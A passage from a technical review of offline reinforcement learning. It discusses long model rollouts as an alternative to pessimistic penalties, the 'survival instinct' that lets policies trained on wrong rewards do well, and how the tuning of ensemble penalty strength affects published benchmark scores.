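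The main limitation, which Sims and colleagues acknowledge, is that dynamics models for the main offline benchmarks are already highly accurate. Edge-of-reach errors therefore dominate there, but a harder environment could combine them with serious model errors. On V-D4RL, a benchmark in which agents learn from images, they kept a dynamics penalty alongside RAVL's five critics because it improved performance, which suggests that model errors matter there too.

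### Long rollouts instead of a penalty

If short rollouts cause the problem, longer ones might solve it without any pessimism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* extends the edge-of-reach analysis and takes this approach. Over a rollout of $H$ steps, repeated updates give the first state a target of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_j+\gamma^H Q(\hat s_H,\pi(\hat s_H)),$$

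where $\hat r_j$ and $\hat s_H$ are predicted rewards and the final predicted state. The critic's estimate at the end has a weight of $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this weight is 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. Longer rollouts make the target depend less on the critic and more on the dynamics model.

The paper's algorithm, NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), also changes the objective. Pessimistic methods try to do well in the worst plausible model, whereas NEUBAY maximizes the average return over plausible models:

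$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim P(m|\mathcal{D})}\left[J(\pi,m)\right],$$

where $J(\pi,m)$ is the policy's return in model $m$ and $P(m|\mathcal{D})$ is the probability of that model given the dataset. The policy has a memory of the episode so far, so it can adapt as it learns which model fits the real environment.

For example, suppose a policy has 100 plays on two slot machines, and the dataset contains only the first, which pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A strong enough uncertainty penalty makes the policy always choose the first machine, earning about 50. A policy with memory can try the second machine for ten plays, then keep whichever seems better. It earns about 90 if the second machine pays 90 percent of the time, and about 46 if it pays 10 percent of the time.

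NEUBAY works as follows:

1. Train 100 dynamics models on the dataset.
2. Draw a starting state from the dataset, together with the real history that led to it.
3. Pick one model and use it for the whole rollout, instead of switching models at every step as MOPO does.
4. Continue until the episode ends or the models' mean predictions disagree more than they do on any state-action pair in the dataset.
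5. Train the policy and critic on a mixture of real and simulated experience, with no deduction for disagreement.

Long rollouts are possible partly because the dynamics models use layer normalization, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, predicted states diverged after about ten steps without it and stayed bounded with it.

Rollouts in NEUBAY often lasted hundreds of steps. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollout was between 256 and 1,000 steps.

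### Where long rollouts compete with pessimism

The table shows NEUBAY's average scores and those of the strongest competitor in each comparison. For Adroit and AntMaze, the comparison includes only model-based competitors. MoMo and LEQ are conservative model-based methods. NeoRL is a benchmark whose datasets come from more deterministic policies and therefore cover fewer actions.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Strongest competitor |
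|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| D4RL Adroit, 6 datasets | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| D4RL AntMaze, 6 datasets | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

On D4RL locomotion, NEUBAY's average matches MOBILE's 80.0 and exceeds EDAC's 76.0. Across all 33 datasets, it sets a new highest mean score on seven, but only three of these improvements are statistically significant.

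NEUBAY's performance depends heavily on the kind of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. For example, it scored 54.2 on hopper-medium, about half MOBILE's score. In AntMaze, narrow data and frequent physical contact make the dynamics hard to model, and rewards are rare.

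*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* also tests NEUBAY with an added uncertainty penalty and no other design changes. The Adroit and AntMaze rows leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero.

| Penalty weight | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
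| Adroit, 3 tasks | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze, 4 tasks | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

With long rollouts, penalizing disagreement barely improves the average score across datasets, as one would expect if the penalty had mainly compensated for short rollouts. But it still helps a lot on some datasets. A suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on hopper-medium and from 24.5 to 48.2 on hopper-random. Pessimism is therefore still useful, though less necessary than its prevalence suggests.

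### Disagreement as a stopping rule

NEUBAY still depends on its ensemble. The 100 models represent the range of plausible environments, and their disagreement determines when a rollout stops. Reducing the ensemble to 20 models lowered the average D4RL locomotion score from 80.1 to 71.6, and with five models the score fell to 65.9.

The stopping rule works only if disagreement is high when predictions become unreliable. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, the rank correlation between disagreement and accumulated prediction error was 0.80. But both could grow with rollout length, so the correlation doesn't show how well disagreement separates good predictions from bad ones at the same step.

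When disagreement stops a rollout, NEUBAY uses the critic to estimate the value of the final state, without adding a negative reward as MOReL does. Disagreement thus limits how far the algorithm relies on the model without penalizing unfamiliar states.

A stricter stopping rule produced the same failure that Sims and colleagues describe, this time with learned dynamics. When rollouts stopped at the 99.9th percentile of disagreement in the dataset instead of the maximum, the D4RL locomotion average fell to 69.6, and it fell further to 45.1 at the 99th percentile and 22.5 at the 90th. In the runs that collapsed, the critic's estimates were far above the policies' actual returns. With the same models and no penalty, the method therefore failed when rollouts were short and succeeded when they were long.

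Adapting during an episode contributes less on these robots. A version without memory, whose policy sees only the current state, averaged 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and 66.8 on NeoRL, where it slightly outperformed the full method. Memory was essential on AntMaze, where removing it lowered the average on four tasks from 43.2 to 1.3.

NEUBAY is also still cautious in some ways. Its training batches can contain a large share of real transitions, which the paper describes as a softer kind of regularization. The paper's definition of explicit conservatism does not include general remedies for overestimation that come from online learning.

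### Training on the wrong reward

An even simpler check is to train without the true reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on offline datasets in which every reward was set to zero, drawn at random between 0 and 1, or reversed in sign. They then measured these policies by the true reward.

The experiments tested five algorithms. Two of them, ATAC and PSPI, are pessimistic methods that look for a critic that fits the data but rates the current policy poorly. CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL) appeared in earlier comparisons. The fifth, the decision transformer, is a sequence model that predicts actions from a desired return and uses no pessimism. The experiments did not include SAC-N, EDAC or any dynamics-model method.

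The table gives normalized scores for three of the algorithms. Behavior cloning scored 53.3 on hopper-medium and 26.7 on hopper-medium-replay.

| Dataset | Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium | PSPI | 94.5 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
| hopper-medium | CQL | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
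| hopper-medium-replay | PSPI | 101.4 | 32.4 | 46.9 | 31.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | CQL | 79.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

On hopper-medium, ATAC scored higher without reward information than with the true reward, and far higher than behavior cloning. Neither return maximization nor plain imitation can explain this result.

### A constraint hidden in the penalty

Li and colleagues explain the result as a combination of pessimism and the way people collect data. Let $\tilde r$ be the wrong reward, and let $c(s,a)$ be 1 for state-action pairs that the data distribution does not cover and 0 for the rest. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

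$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad V^\pi_c\le0,$$

where $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ and $V^\pi_c$ are the expected discounted sums of $\tilde r$ and $c$ under the policy. The constraint says that the policy must never leave the data. No one writes it into the algorithm.

The proof considers every reward function that agrees with $\tilde r$ on the data, regardless of its values elsewhere. A pessimistic algorithm has to perform nearly as well as possible under all of these functions, because the data are consistent with all of them. One such function is $\tilde r-\lambda c$, which subtracts a large $\lambda$ at each step outside the data. A policy can do well under this reward only if it rarely leaves the data. The researchers call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct and prove it for idealized versions of ATAC, PSPI, MOPO, MOReL and several other methods.

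The constraint covers all future steps. Suppose all rewards are zero, each step outside the data carries a penalty of 1, and $\gamma=0.99$. An action that leads permanently out of the data after 100 steps has a value of $-0.99^{100}/0.01\approx-37$, while one that never leads out has a value of 0. Behavior cloning doesn't compare these values, so it can choose a recorded action that leads outside the data, particularly if the recording stopped soon afterward.

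The pessimism has to be stronger when rewards are negated. An expert Hopper policy earns about 3.3 per step, which becomes about −3.3 after negation. The learned policy then prefers actions in the data only if all actions outside it have even lower estimated values.

A policy that stays within the data behaves well only if the data are biased toward good behavior, which Li and colleagues call a positive data bias. Hopper has this bias because an episode ends when the robot falls. In hopper-medium, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length, so the longest episodes are also the best. When trained with zero rewards, ATAC's policy stayed upright for an average of 999.7 of the 1,000 possible steps, compared with 457 in the dataset and 808 for ATAC trained with the true rewards.

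Expert data have a different positive bias. If an optimal policy generated every transition, a learned policy can stay within the data only by acting optimally, regardless of the reward labels.

### What the relabeling experiment leaves in

In the relabeled Hopper and Walker2d datasets, Li and colleagues also removed the transitions in which the robot falls. This makes the remaining data safer and indirectly signals to the algorithm that falling is undesirable.

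This probably explains much of ATAC's surprising result on hopper-random. ATAC scored 5.6 on the original dataset, 22.6 with zero rewards and 30.5 with negated ones. But it scored 18.8 with the true rewards once the falls were removed, so most of the apparent advantage of zero rewards comes from removing the falls. On hopper-medium, removing them raised ATAC's true-reward score only from 84.8 to 88.1.

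The researchers also used the true reward to choose settings, though never for training. For algorithms with adjustable pessimism, they tried up to four combinations of settings for each dataset and each kind of reward, and chose the one that performed best under the true reward. The final scores come from ten new runs.

The decision transformer has no pessimism, yet it scored between 62.4 and 63.5 on hopper-medium under all four kinds of reward. It may imitate the data in a way that depends little on the reward. Insensitivity to reward is therefore not enough to show that an algorithm has a survival instinct.

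### Where wrong rewards fail

The effect weakens when there are many ways to stay within the data. Medium-replay datasets come from a series of policies, good and bad, so the algorithm needs the reward to choose between them. This explains why ATAC's score on hopper-medium-replay drops from 101.5 to between 48.1 and 77.2. Li and colleagues point out that more diverse data can therefore hurt when the reward labels are poor.

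HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length does not depend on the quality of the behavior. On halfcheetah-medium, CQL scored 57.2 with the true reward and about 43 with each wrong reward. Behavior cloning also scored about 43 in An and colleagues' experiments. With a wrong reward and no useful bias in the data, pessimism produced little more than imitation on this dataset.

Some failures come from the algorithm. CQL scored 81.4 on walker2d-medium with the true reward but only 2.0 with zero rewards, even though that dataset has a strong length bias and ATAC and PSPI generally did well on it.

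The researchers found a related bias in 15 robot manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, where ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards usually matched or beat behavior cloning. They had changed the tasks so that an episode ended when the robot reached its goal. The algorithms treat such an ending as a safe state that lasts forever, while the data from a failed attempt just stops. The original tasks have no such endings, and the researchers say data from them would not generally have the bias.

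When the data is biased towards bad behavior, the same tendency to stay in the data could prevent an algorithm from learning the right behavior even with correct rewards.

### What this means for ensemble scores

Critic ensembles may well produce the same survival instinct. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' analysis of infinitely wide critics, disagreement depends on the initial weights and the state-action pairs in the data, but not on the rewards. For a fixed policy, the penalty is therefore the same under true, zero and negated rewards. With zero rewards, the unpenalized estimate is zero, so the policy's only objective is to avoid disagreement. This is an inference from the theory, and finite networks could behave differently.

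Hopper-medium was the clearest case for large or diversified ensembles, with SAC-N and EDAC both scoring just over 100. Yet ATAC reached 94.0 on the same dataset with every reward set to zero. A score near 100 there shows that the policy stays upright and keeps moving as the recorded robot did, but it is little evidence that the critics estimate returns accurately.

Other datasets provide stronger evidence that the value estimates are useful. On hopper-medium-replay, SAC-N scored 100.9, while ATAC trained with wrong rewards scored at most 77.2. On halfcheetah-medium, SAC-N scored 67.5, while CQL trained with wrong rewards scored about 43. Staying within the data is unlikely to explain these results alone.

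Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as a control, and they propose a measure of a dataset's bias. If $J^*$ is the best achievable return and $J_{\text{wrong}}$ is the lowest return from the three kinds of wrong reward, the measure is

$$\frac{J^*}{\max(J^*-J_{\text{wrong}},\,0)}.$$

ATAC's normalized scores are about 12 on hopper-medium and 1.9 on hopper-medium-replay, taking 100 as the best. Running the same control on SAC-N and EDAC would show how much of their score on each dataset depends on learning from the reward.

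## How the strength of the penalty is chosen

Li and colleagues trained policies on wrong rewards but used the true reward to choose their settings. Many scores for ensemble methods depend on a similar choice. Each method has at least one free number that sets the strength of the disagreement penalty, and an offline dataset does not determine its value. If researchers choose that number by running policies in the simulator, part of a policy's success comes from their search rather than from the ensemble.

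### Published settings

In SAC-N, the number to tune is the ensemble size $N$. EDAC adds a second, the weight $\eta$ of its diversity term. It uses 10 critics on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and 50 on Hopper. The table gives the values that An and colleagues selected for each Gym-MuJoCo dataset.

| Data | HalfCheetah, $N$ (SAC-N) | HalfCheetah, $\eta$ (EDAC) | Hopper, $N$ | Hopper, $\eta$ | Walker2d, $N$ | Walker2d, $\eta$ |
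|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 10 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| medium | 10 | 1 | 500 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| medium-replay | 10 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| full-replay | 10 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| medium-expert | 10 | 5 | 200 | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| expert | 10 | 1 | 500 | 1 | 100 | 5 |

The settings for SAC-N and EDAC were meant to be consistent across each robot's datasets, so some values, such as the 200 critics on Hopper's replay datasets, are larger than necessary. On Adroit, SAC-N used 100 critics for every dataset. EDAC used 20 critics on the two pen datasets, with $\eta=1{,}000$ for the human demonstrations and $\eta=10$ for the cloned data. On the other six Adroit datasets, it used 50 critics and $\eta=200$.

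MSG has two numbers, the weight $\beta$ on disagreement and the weight $\alpha$ on the CQL-style term. Ghasemipour and colleagues report these settings for AntMaze:

| Dataset | $\beta$, 64 critics | $\alpha$, 64 critics | $\beta$, 4 critics | $\alpha$, 4 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| umaze-diverse | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| medium-play | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.1 |
| medium-diverse | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
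| large-play | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| large-diverse | 8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.1 |

The model-based methods also have hyperparameters that researchers must choose. Yu and colleagues had to set MOPO's $\lambda$ and rollout length, and Kidambi and colleagues had to set MOReL's disagreement threshold.

Researchers still set the penalty by hand in 2026. In their OGBench experiments, Sochopoulos and colleagues train ten critics towards a shared target that subtracts $\rho$ times their spread. They set $\rho$ to 0.5 on the puzzle, scene, cube and AntMaze tasks and to 0 on the humanoid mazes. They took this setup from an earlier 2026 paper by Li and Levine, *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, and give no reason for these values of $\rho$.

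The humanoid mazes may use $\rho=0$ because penalties in a shared target add up over a long task. These mazes use $\gamma=0.995$, so a constant penalty adds up to about twice its total at $\gamma=0.99$. But the giant AntMaze also uses $\gamma=0.995$ and keeps $\rho=0.5$, so the discount factor cannot be the whole explanation.

On the humanoid mazes, the target does not include critic disagreement, but the method still succeeds 82 percent of the time on the medium maze. Its policy learns from recorded actions, weighted by the critics' estimates of how good those actions are, and this probably keeps the policy near the data without a penalty.

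*GEM* applies its penalty only after training. It proposes up to 1,024 candidate actions, scores each by the mean of the critics' estimates minus $\lambda$ times their spread, and adds a bonus for resembling the dataset's actions. The selected $\lambda$ was 3.5 on AntMaze and 1 on both locomotion and Maze2D, a simpler maze domain.

These penalties can all be expressed in standard deviations of the ensemble. The values for REDQ and SAC-N assume independent normal errors.

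| Method | Penalty in standard deviations | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| REDQ | 0.56 | Target |
| SAC-N on Gym-MuJoCo | 1.56 to 3.03 | Target and actor |
| MSG on AntMaze | 4 or 8 | Actor |
| GEM | 1 or 3.5 | Choice among candidate actions |
| Sochopoulos and colleagues on OGBench | 0 or 0.5 | Target |

Some of this variation is reasonable, because a penalty accumulates from step to step when it is in the target but not when it is in the actor's objective. However, the coefficient also changes between tasks within a single algorithm. If the critics' spread measured error on a fixed scale, one coefficient per algorithm should be enough.

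### How the papers picked their settings

For SAC-N, An and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 20 critics on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They went up to 100 on walker2d-expert and tried 100 to 1,000 on Hopper. For EDAC on Gym-MuJoCo, they tried 10, 20 and 50 critics and $\eta$ values of 0, 1 and 5. Their appendix gives no rule for choosing among these settings without testing them in the environment.

Several of their other choices clearly used measured returns. For each dataset, they looked for the smallest ensemble size $N$ that matched the reported performance. They chose $\eta$ on pen-cloned based on performance late in training. They stopped every Adroit run after 200,000 steps because CQL's performance fell after that point. For the random ensemble mixture baseline, they tried nine ensemble sizes and reported the best score, so the search helped the baselines as well.

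To tune MSG on Gym-MuJoCo, Ghasemipour and colleagues tried 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\alpha$, trained each twice, and evaluated each run for 100 episodes, for a total of 2,400 episodes per dataset. On HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the evaluations took 2.4 million simulator steps, more than twice the size of the medium dataset. The policies never trained on those steps, but the results determined which setting appeared in the summary.

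The MSG experiments gave CQL and F-BRC the same number of trials and reported results for every setting, so readers can see how much the choice of setting matters. However, the advice for new datasets depends on returns. After finding a workable $\alpha$, the user should check whether less pessimism leads to a better policy, and the only direct way to check is to run the policy.

Kidambi and colleagues also tuned MOReL by running policies in the real environment. *GEM* lets users change $\lambda$ without retraining, and it uses only two combinations of settings for three groups of tasks. It selects them with what it calls a held-out validation protocol. This avoids using true returns if the protocol holds out part of the dataset, but if it holds out simulator episodes, it protects against lucky results while still selecting on true returns.

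### What selection can hide

Choosing the coefficient $\beta$ to minimize average bias against true returns can make an uninformative penalty look accurate. Suppose a critic overestimates three actions by 2, 6 and 10. One ensemble has spreads of 1, 3 and 5 on these actions, and another has a spread of 3 on each. With $\beta=2$, the first ensemble's penalty removes each error exactly, while the second's leaves errors of −4, 0 and +4. The average error is zero in both cases, so this method would choose $\beta=2$ for both ensembles, although only the first ensemble's disagreement tracks the error.

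Searches over penalty strength usually compare policy returns rather than bias, but they have a similar weakness, because they find a penalty's best strength whether or not the penalty is informative. After such a search, SAC-RND's novelty penalty, which doesn't depend on value estimates, matched EDAC's average score.

A useful control would shuffle the critics' spreads across state-action pairs and then retune the coefficient with the same number of trials. Any advantage the real spreads still had would have to come from which state-action pairs the critics disagree on.

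Reporting only the best of several settings also inflates scores through luck. If eight settings are equally good and their measured averages have a standard error of $s$, the highest average will be about $1.42\,s$ too high. MSG's AntMaze scores are the best of eight settings with five runs each. On large-play, MSG scored 72.6 with 64 critics, with a reported spread of 7.0. If that spread is the standard deviation across runs, $s$ is 3.1 and luck could add about 4.5 points, far less than MSG's 33-point lead over IQL. With four critics, luck could add 9.4 points, which is more than MSG's lead of 7.2.

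Retraining with the best setting on new random seeds removes this inflation. Ghasemipour and colleagues did this on RL Unplugged, another offline benchmark. They searched with two runs per setting, then trained five more times with the best setting to get the final scores, though they still chose the setting using true returns.

### Counting the tuning budget

Offline reinforcement learning is meant for use when trying out policies is expensive or dangerous, so a fair comparison should count the trials each method uses. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier work for tuning through extensive, often undocumented evaluation in the environment, and proposes a protocol that states how much online tuning each method receives.

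EDAC's published sweep on Hopper shows how much trying a few values of $\eta$ can affect the score. The following calculation uses An and colleagues' average scores with 50 critics and the three values of $\eta$ in their main search. For each dataset, it draws one, two or three of these at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Values of $\eta$ tried per dataset | Expected average over six Hopper datasets |
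|---|---|
| 1 | 69.3 |
| 2 | 89.9 |
| 3 | 92.5 |

Without access to returns, choosing at random from the same three values would lower the score by about 23 points. But good performance doesn't require tuning $\eta$ separately for each dataset. Setting $\eta=1$ throughout gives a score of 89.3, and values of 0.5 and 2 give 88.5 and 87.0. An and colleagues note this wide range of good settings, which makes EDAC much easier to use on a new Hopper dataset than the result for one random trial suggests. The range doesn't carry over to every task, and the values selected on Adroit were between 10 and 1,000.

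Letting every method try the same number of settings is fairer than leaving the number open, but it still favors methods whose scores vary greatly between settings, because a method that works equally well at all its settings gains nothing from trying a second one. A fair comparison therefore has to show scores for several limits on the number of settings tried, including a limit of one.

Model-based methods can gain even more from tuning. Lu and colleagues used a single hyperparameter value across all environments and report a 43 percent improvement over a method tuned by grid search. They then jointly tuned the type of penalty, its weight, the rollout length and the number of models with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. The best configurations were very different from the hand-tuned ones and scored much higher. They typically combined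 longer rollouts with larger penalties.

MOPO's published scores therefore partly reflect which hyperparameter values were searched. The gain from longer rollouts also fits the edge-of-reach explanation, so a higher score after joint tuning is not evidence that the penalty measures uncertainty better.

### Choosing from the dataset alone

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that another policy, the behavior policy, collected. If it were accurate, a researcher could train policies with several penalty strengths and choose the best without running any of them. The data contain true rewards, but the behavior policy earned them, so they don't directly measure the learned policies' returns.

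One approach, fitted Q evaluation, trains a new critic for each finished policy and averages the critic's values over the starting states. The critic's training targets again require values for the policy's own next actions, which may be missing from the data. A weak penalty lets the policy move farther from the data, where the new critic is more likely to overestimate the policy's value. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate can therefore favor a penalty that is too weak.

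The critics from training are no better for choosing $\beta$. For a fixed policy and ensemble, $\bar{Q}-\beta\sigma$ is highest when $\beta$ is smallest, so comparing penalized values favors the weakest penalty. Comparing the unpenalized mean $\bar{Q}$ can also fail. In An and colleagues' test of a variance bonus, the policy whose value estimates overflowed earned only about a tenth of EDAC's return.

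A dynamics model can also be used to evaluate policies, but a policy trained in that model may have learned to exploit its errors. In MOReL's Hopper experiment, the policy trained without a threshold had the highest predicted return, but its actual return was about a fifth lower than the best policy's.

Importance sampling avoids both critics and models. It multiplies the return of each recorded episode by

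$$w=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)},$$

where $\mu$ is the behavior policy. Episodes that the new policy would be more likely to produce count for more. The average is unbiased if $\mu$ is known and gives some probability to every action that $\pi$ might take, but its variance can be enormous.

Suppose both policies choose actions from normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the new policy shifts each of Hopper's three action components by a tenth of that standard deviation. The mean of $w$ is 1, while its mean square is

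$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]=e^{3\times0.1^2\,T}=e^{0.03\,T}.$$

For an episode of 1,000 steps, this is about $10^{13}$. By the usual rule for effective sample size, roughly that many recorded episodes would be equivalent to one episode from the new policy. For the first 300 steps alone, the figure is about 8,000. Hopper-medium contains only about 2,200 episodes, so importance sampling cannot reliably compare policies there, even when they differ this little from the behavior policy.

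UNIQ's conformal threshold also scales the penalty offline without using returns from the learned policy. Offline selection remains an important gap because, as Lu and colleagues note, Paine and colleagues (2020) found that offline algorithms were brittle to the choice of hyperparameters.

### Learning the strength from experience

An online agent can adjust its pessimism while it learns. AEA does so by comparing critic estimates with their targets. *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead uses a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among a few values of the coefficient on critic disagreement and learns from the results.

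The bandit gives each option $j$ a weight $w_j$ and chooses it for the next episode with probability $p_j$, proportional to $e^{w_j}$. After episode $m$, it updates the weight of the option it used:

$$w_j\leftarrow w_j+\nu\,\frac{R_m-R_{m-1}}{p_j}.$$

Here $R_m$ is the return of the episode and $\nu$ is a step size. If the return improved, the bandit becomes more likely to choose that option again. Dividing by $p_j$ makes up for options the bandit rarely tries. The method can therefore change its level of pessimism during training, which is useful because the best level varies between tasks and stages of learning.

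This signal consists of true returns, so the method does not solve the offline problem. One could use a bandit to choose among policies already trained offline, but each choice would require an episode in the environment, which would have to count towards the tuning budget. The feedback is also noisy, because a return can improve due to earlier updates or a lucky starting state even if the current coefficient is poor.

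Real experience can reduce the need for a penalty. Sochopoulos and colleagues used two critics and set $\rho$ to zero in their experiments on physical robots. For policies trained on a single task, they alternated between collecting ten episodes with the current policy and training on all the data. The average success rate on three tasks rose from 36 to 86 percent.

Another approach postpones the choice until the policy is in use. APE-V, from *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022), uses offline data to train a policy that takes a set of weights over the ensemble's critics as an extra input. During an episode, the algorithm gives more weight to critics whose values fit the observed transitions, and the policy adapts to the new weights. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the level of confidence an input to the critic,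 so the agent can change how conservative it is without retraining.

APE-V's signal uses true rewards and next states from the learned policy's episode, but does not need the complete return. Suppose two critics both give the current state a value of 10. The agent receives a reward of 1, and the critics give the next state values of 9 and 4. With $\gamma=0.99$, their targets are 9.91 and 4.96. The transition fits the first critic much better because its estimate of 10 is closer to its target.

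The comparison can only favor one critic over another, so it depends on at least one critic being roughly right. An overestimate shared by all the critics would barely affect it, just as it barely changes the Bellman errors in UNIQ.
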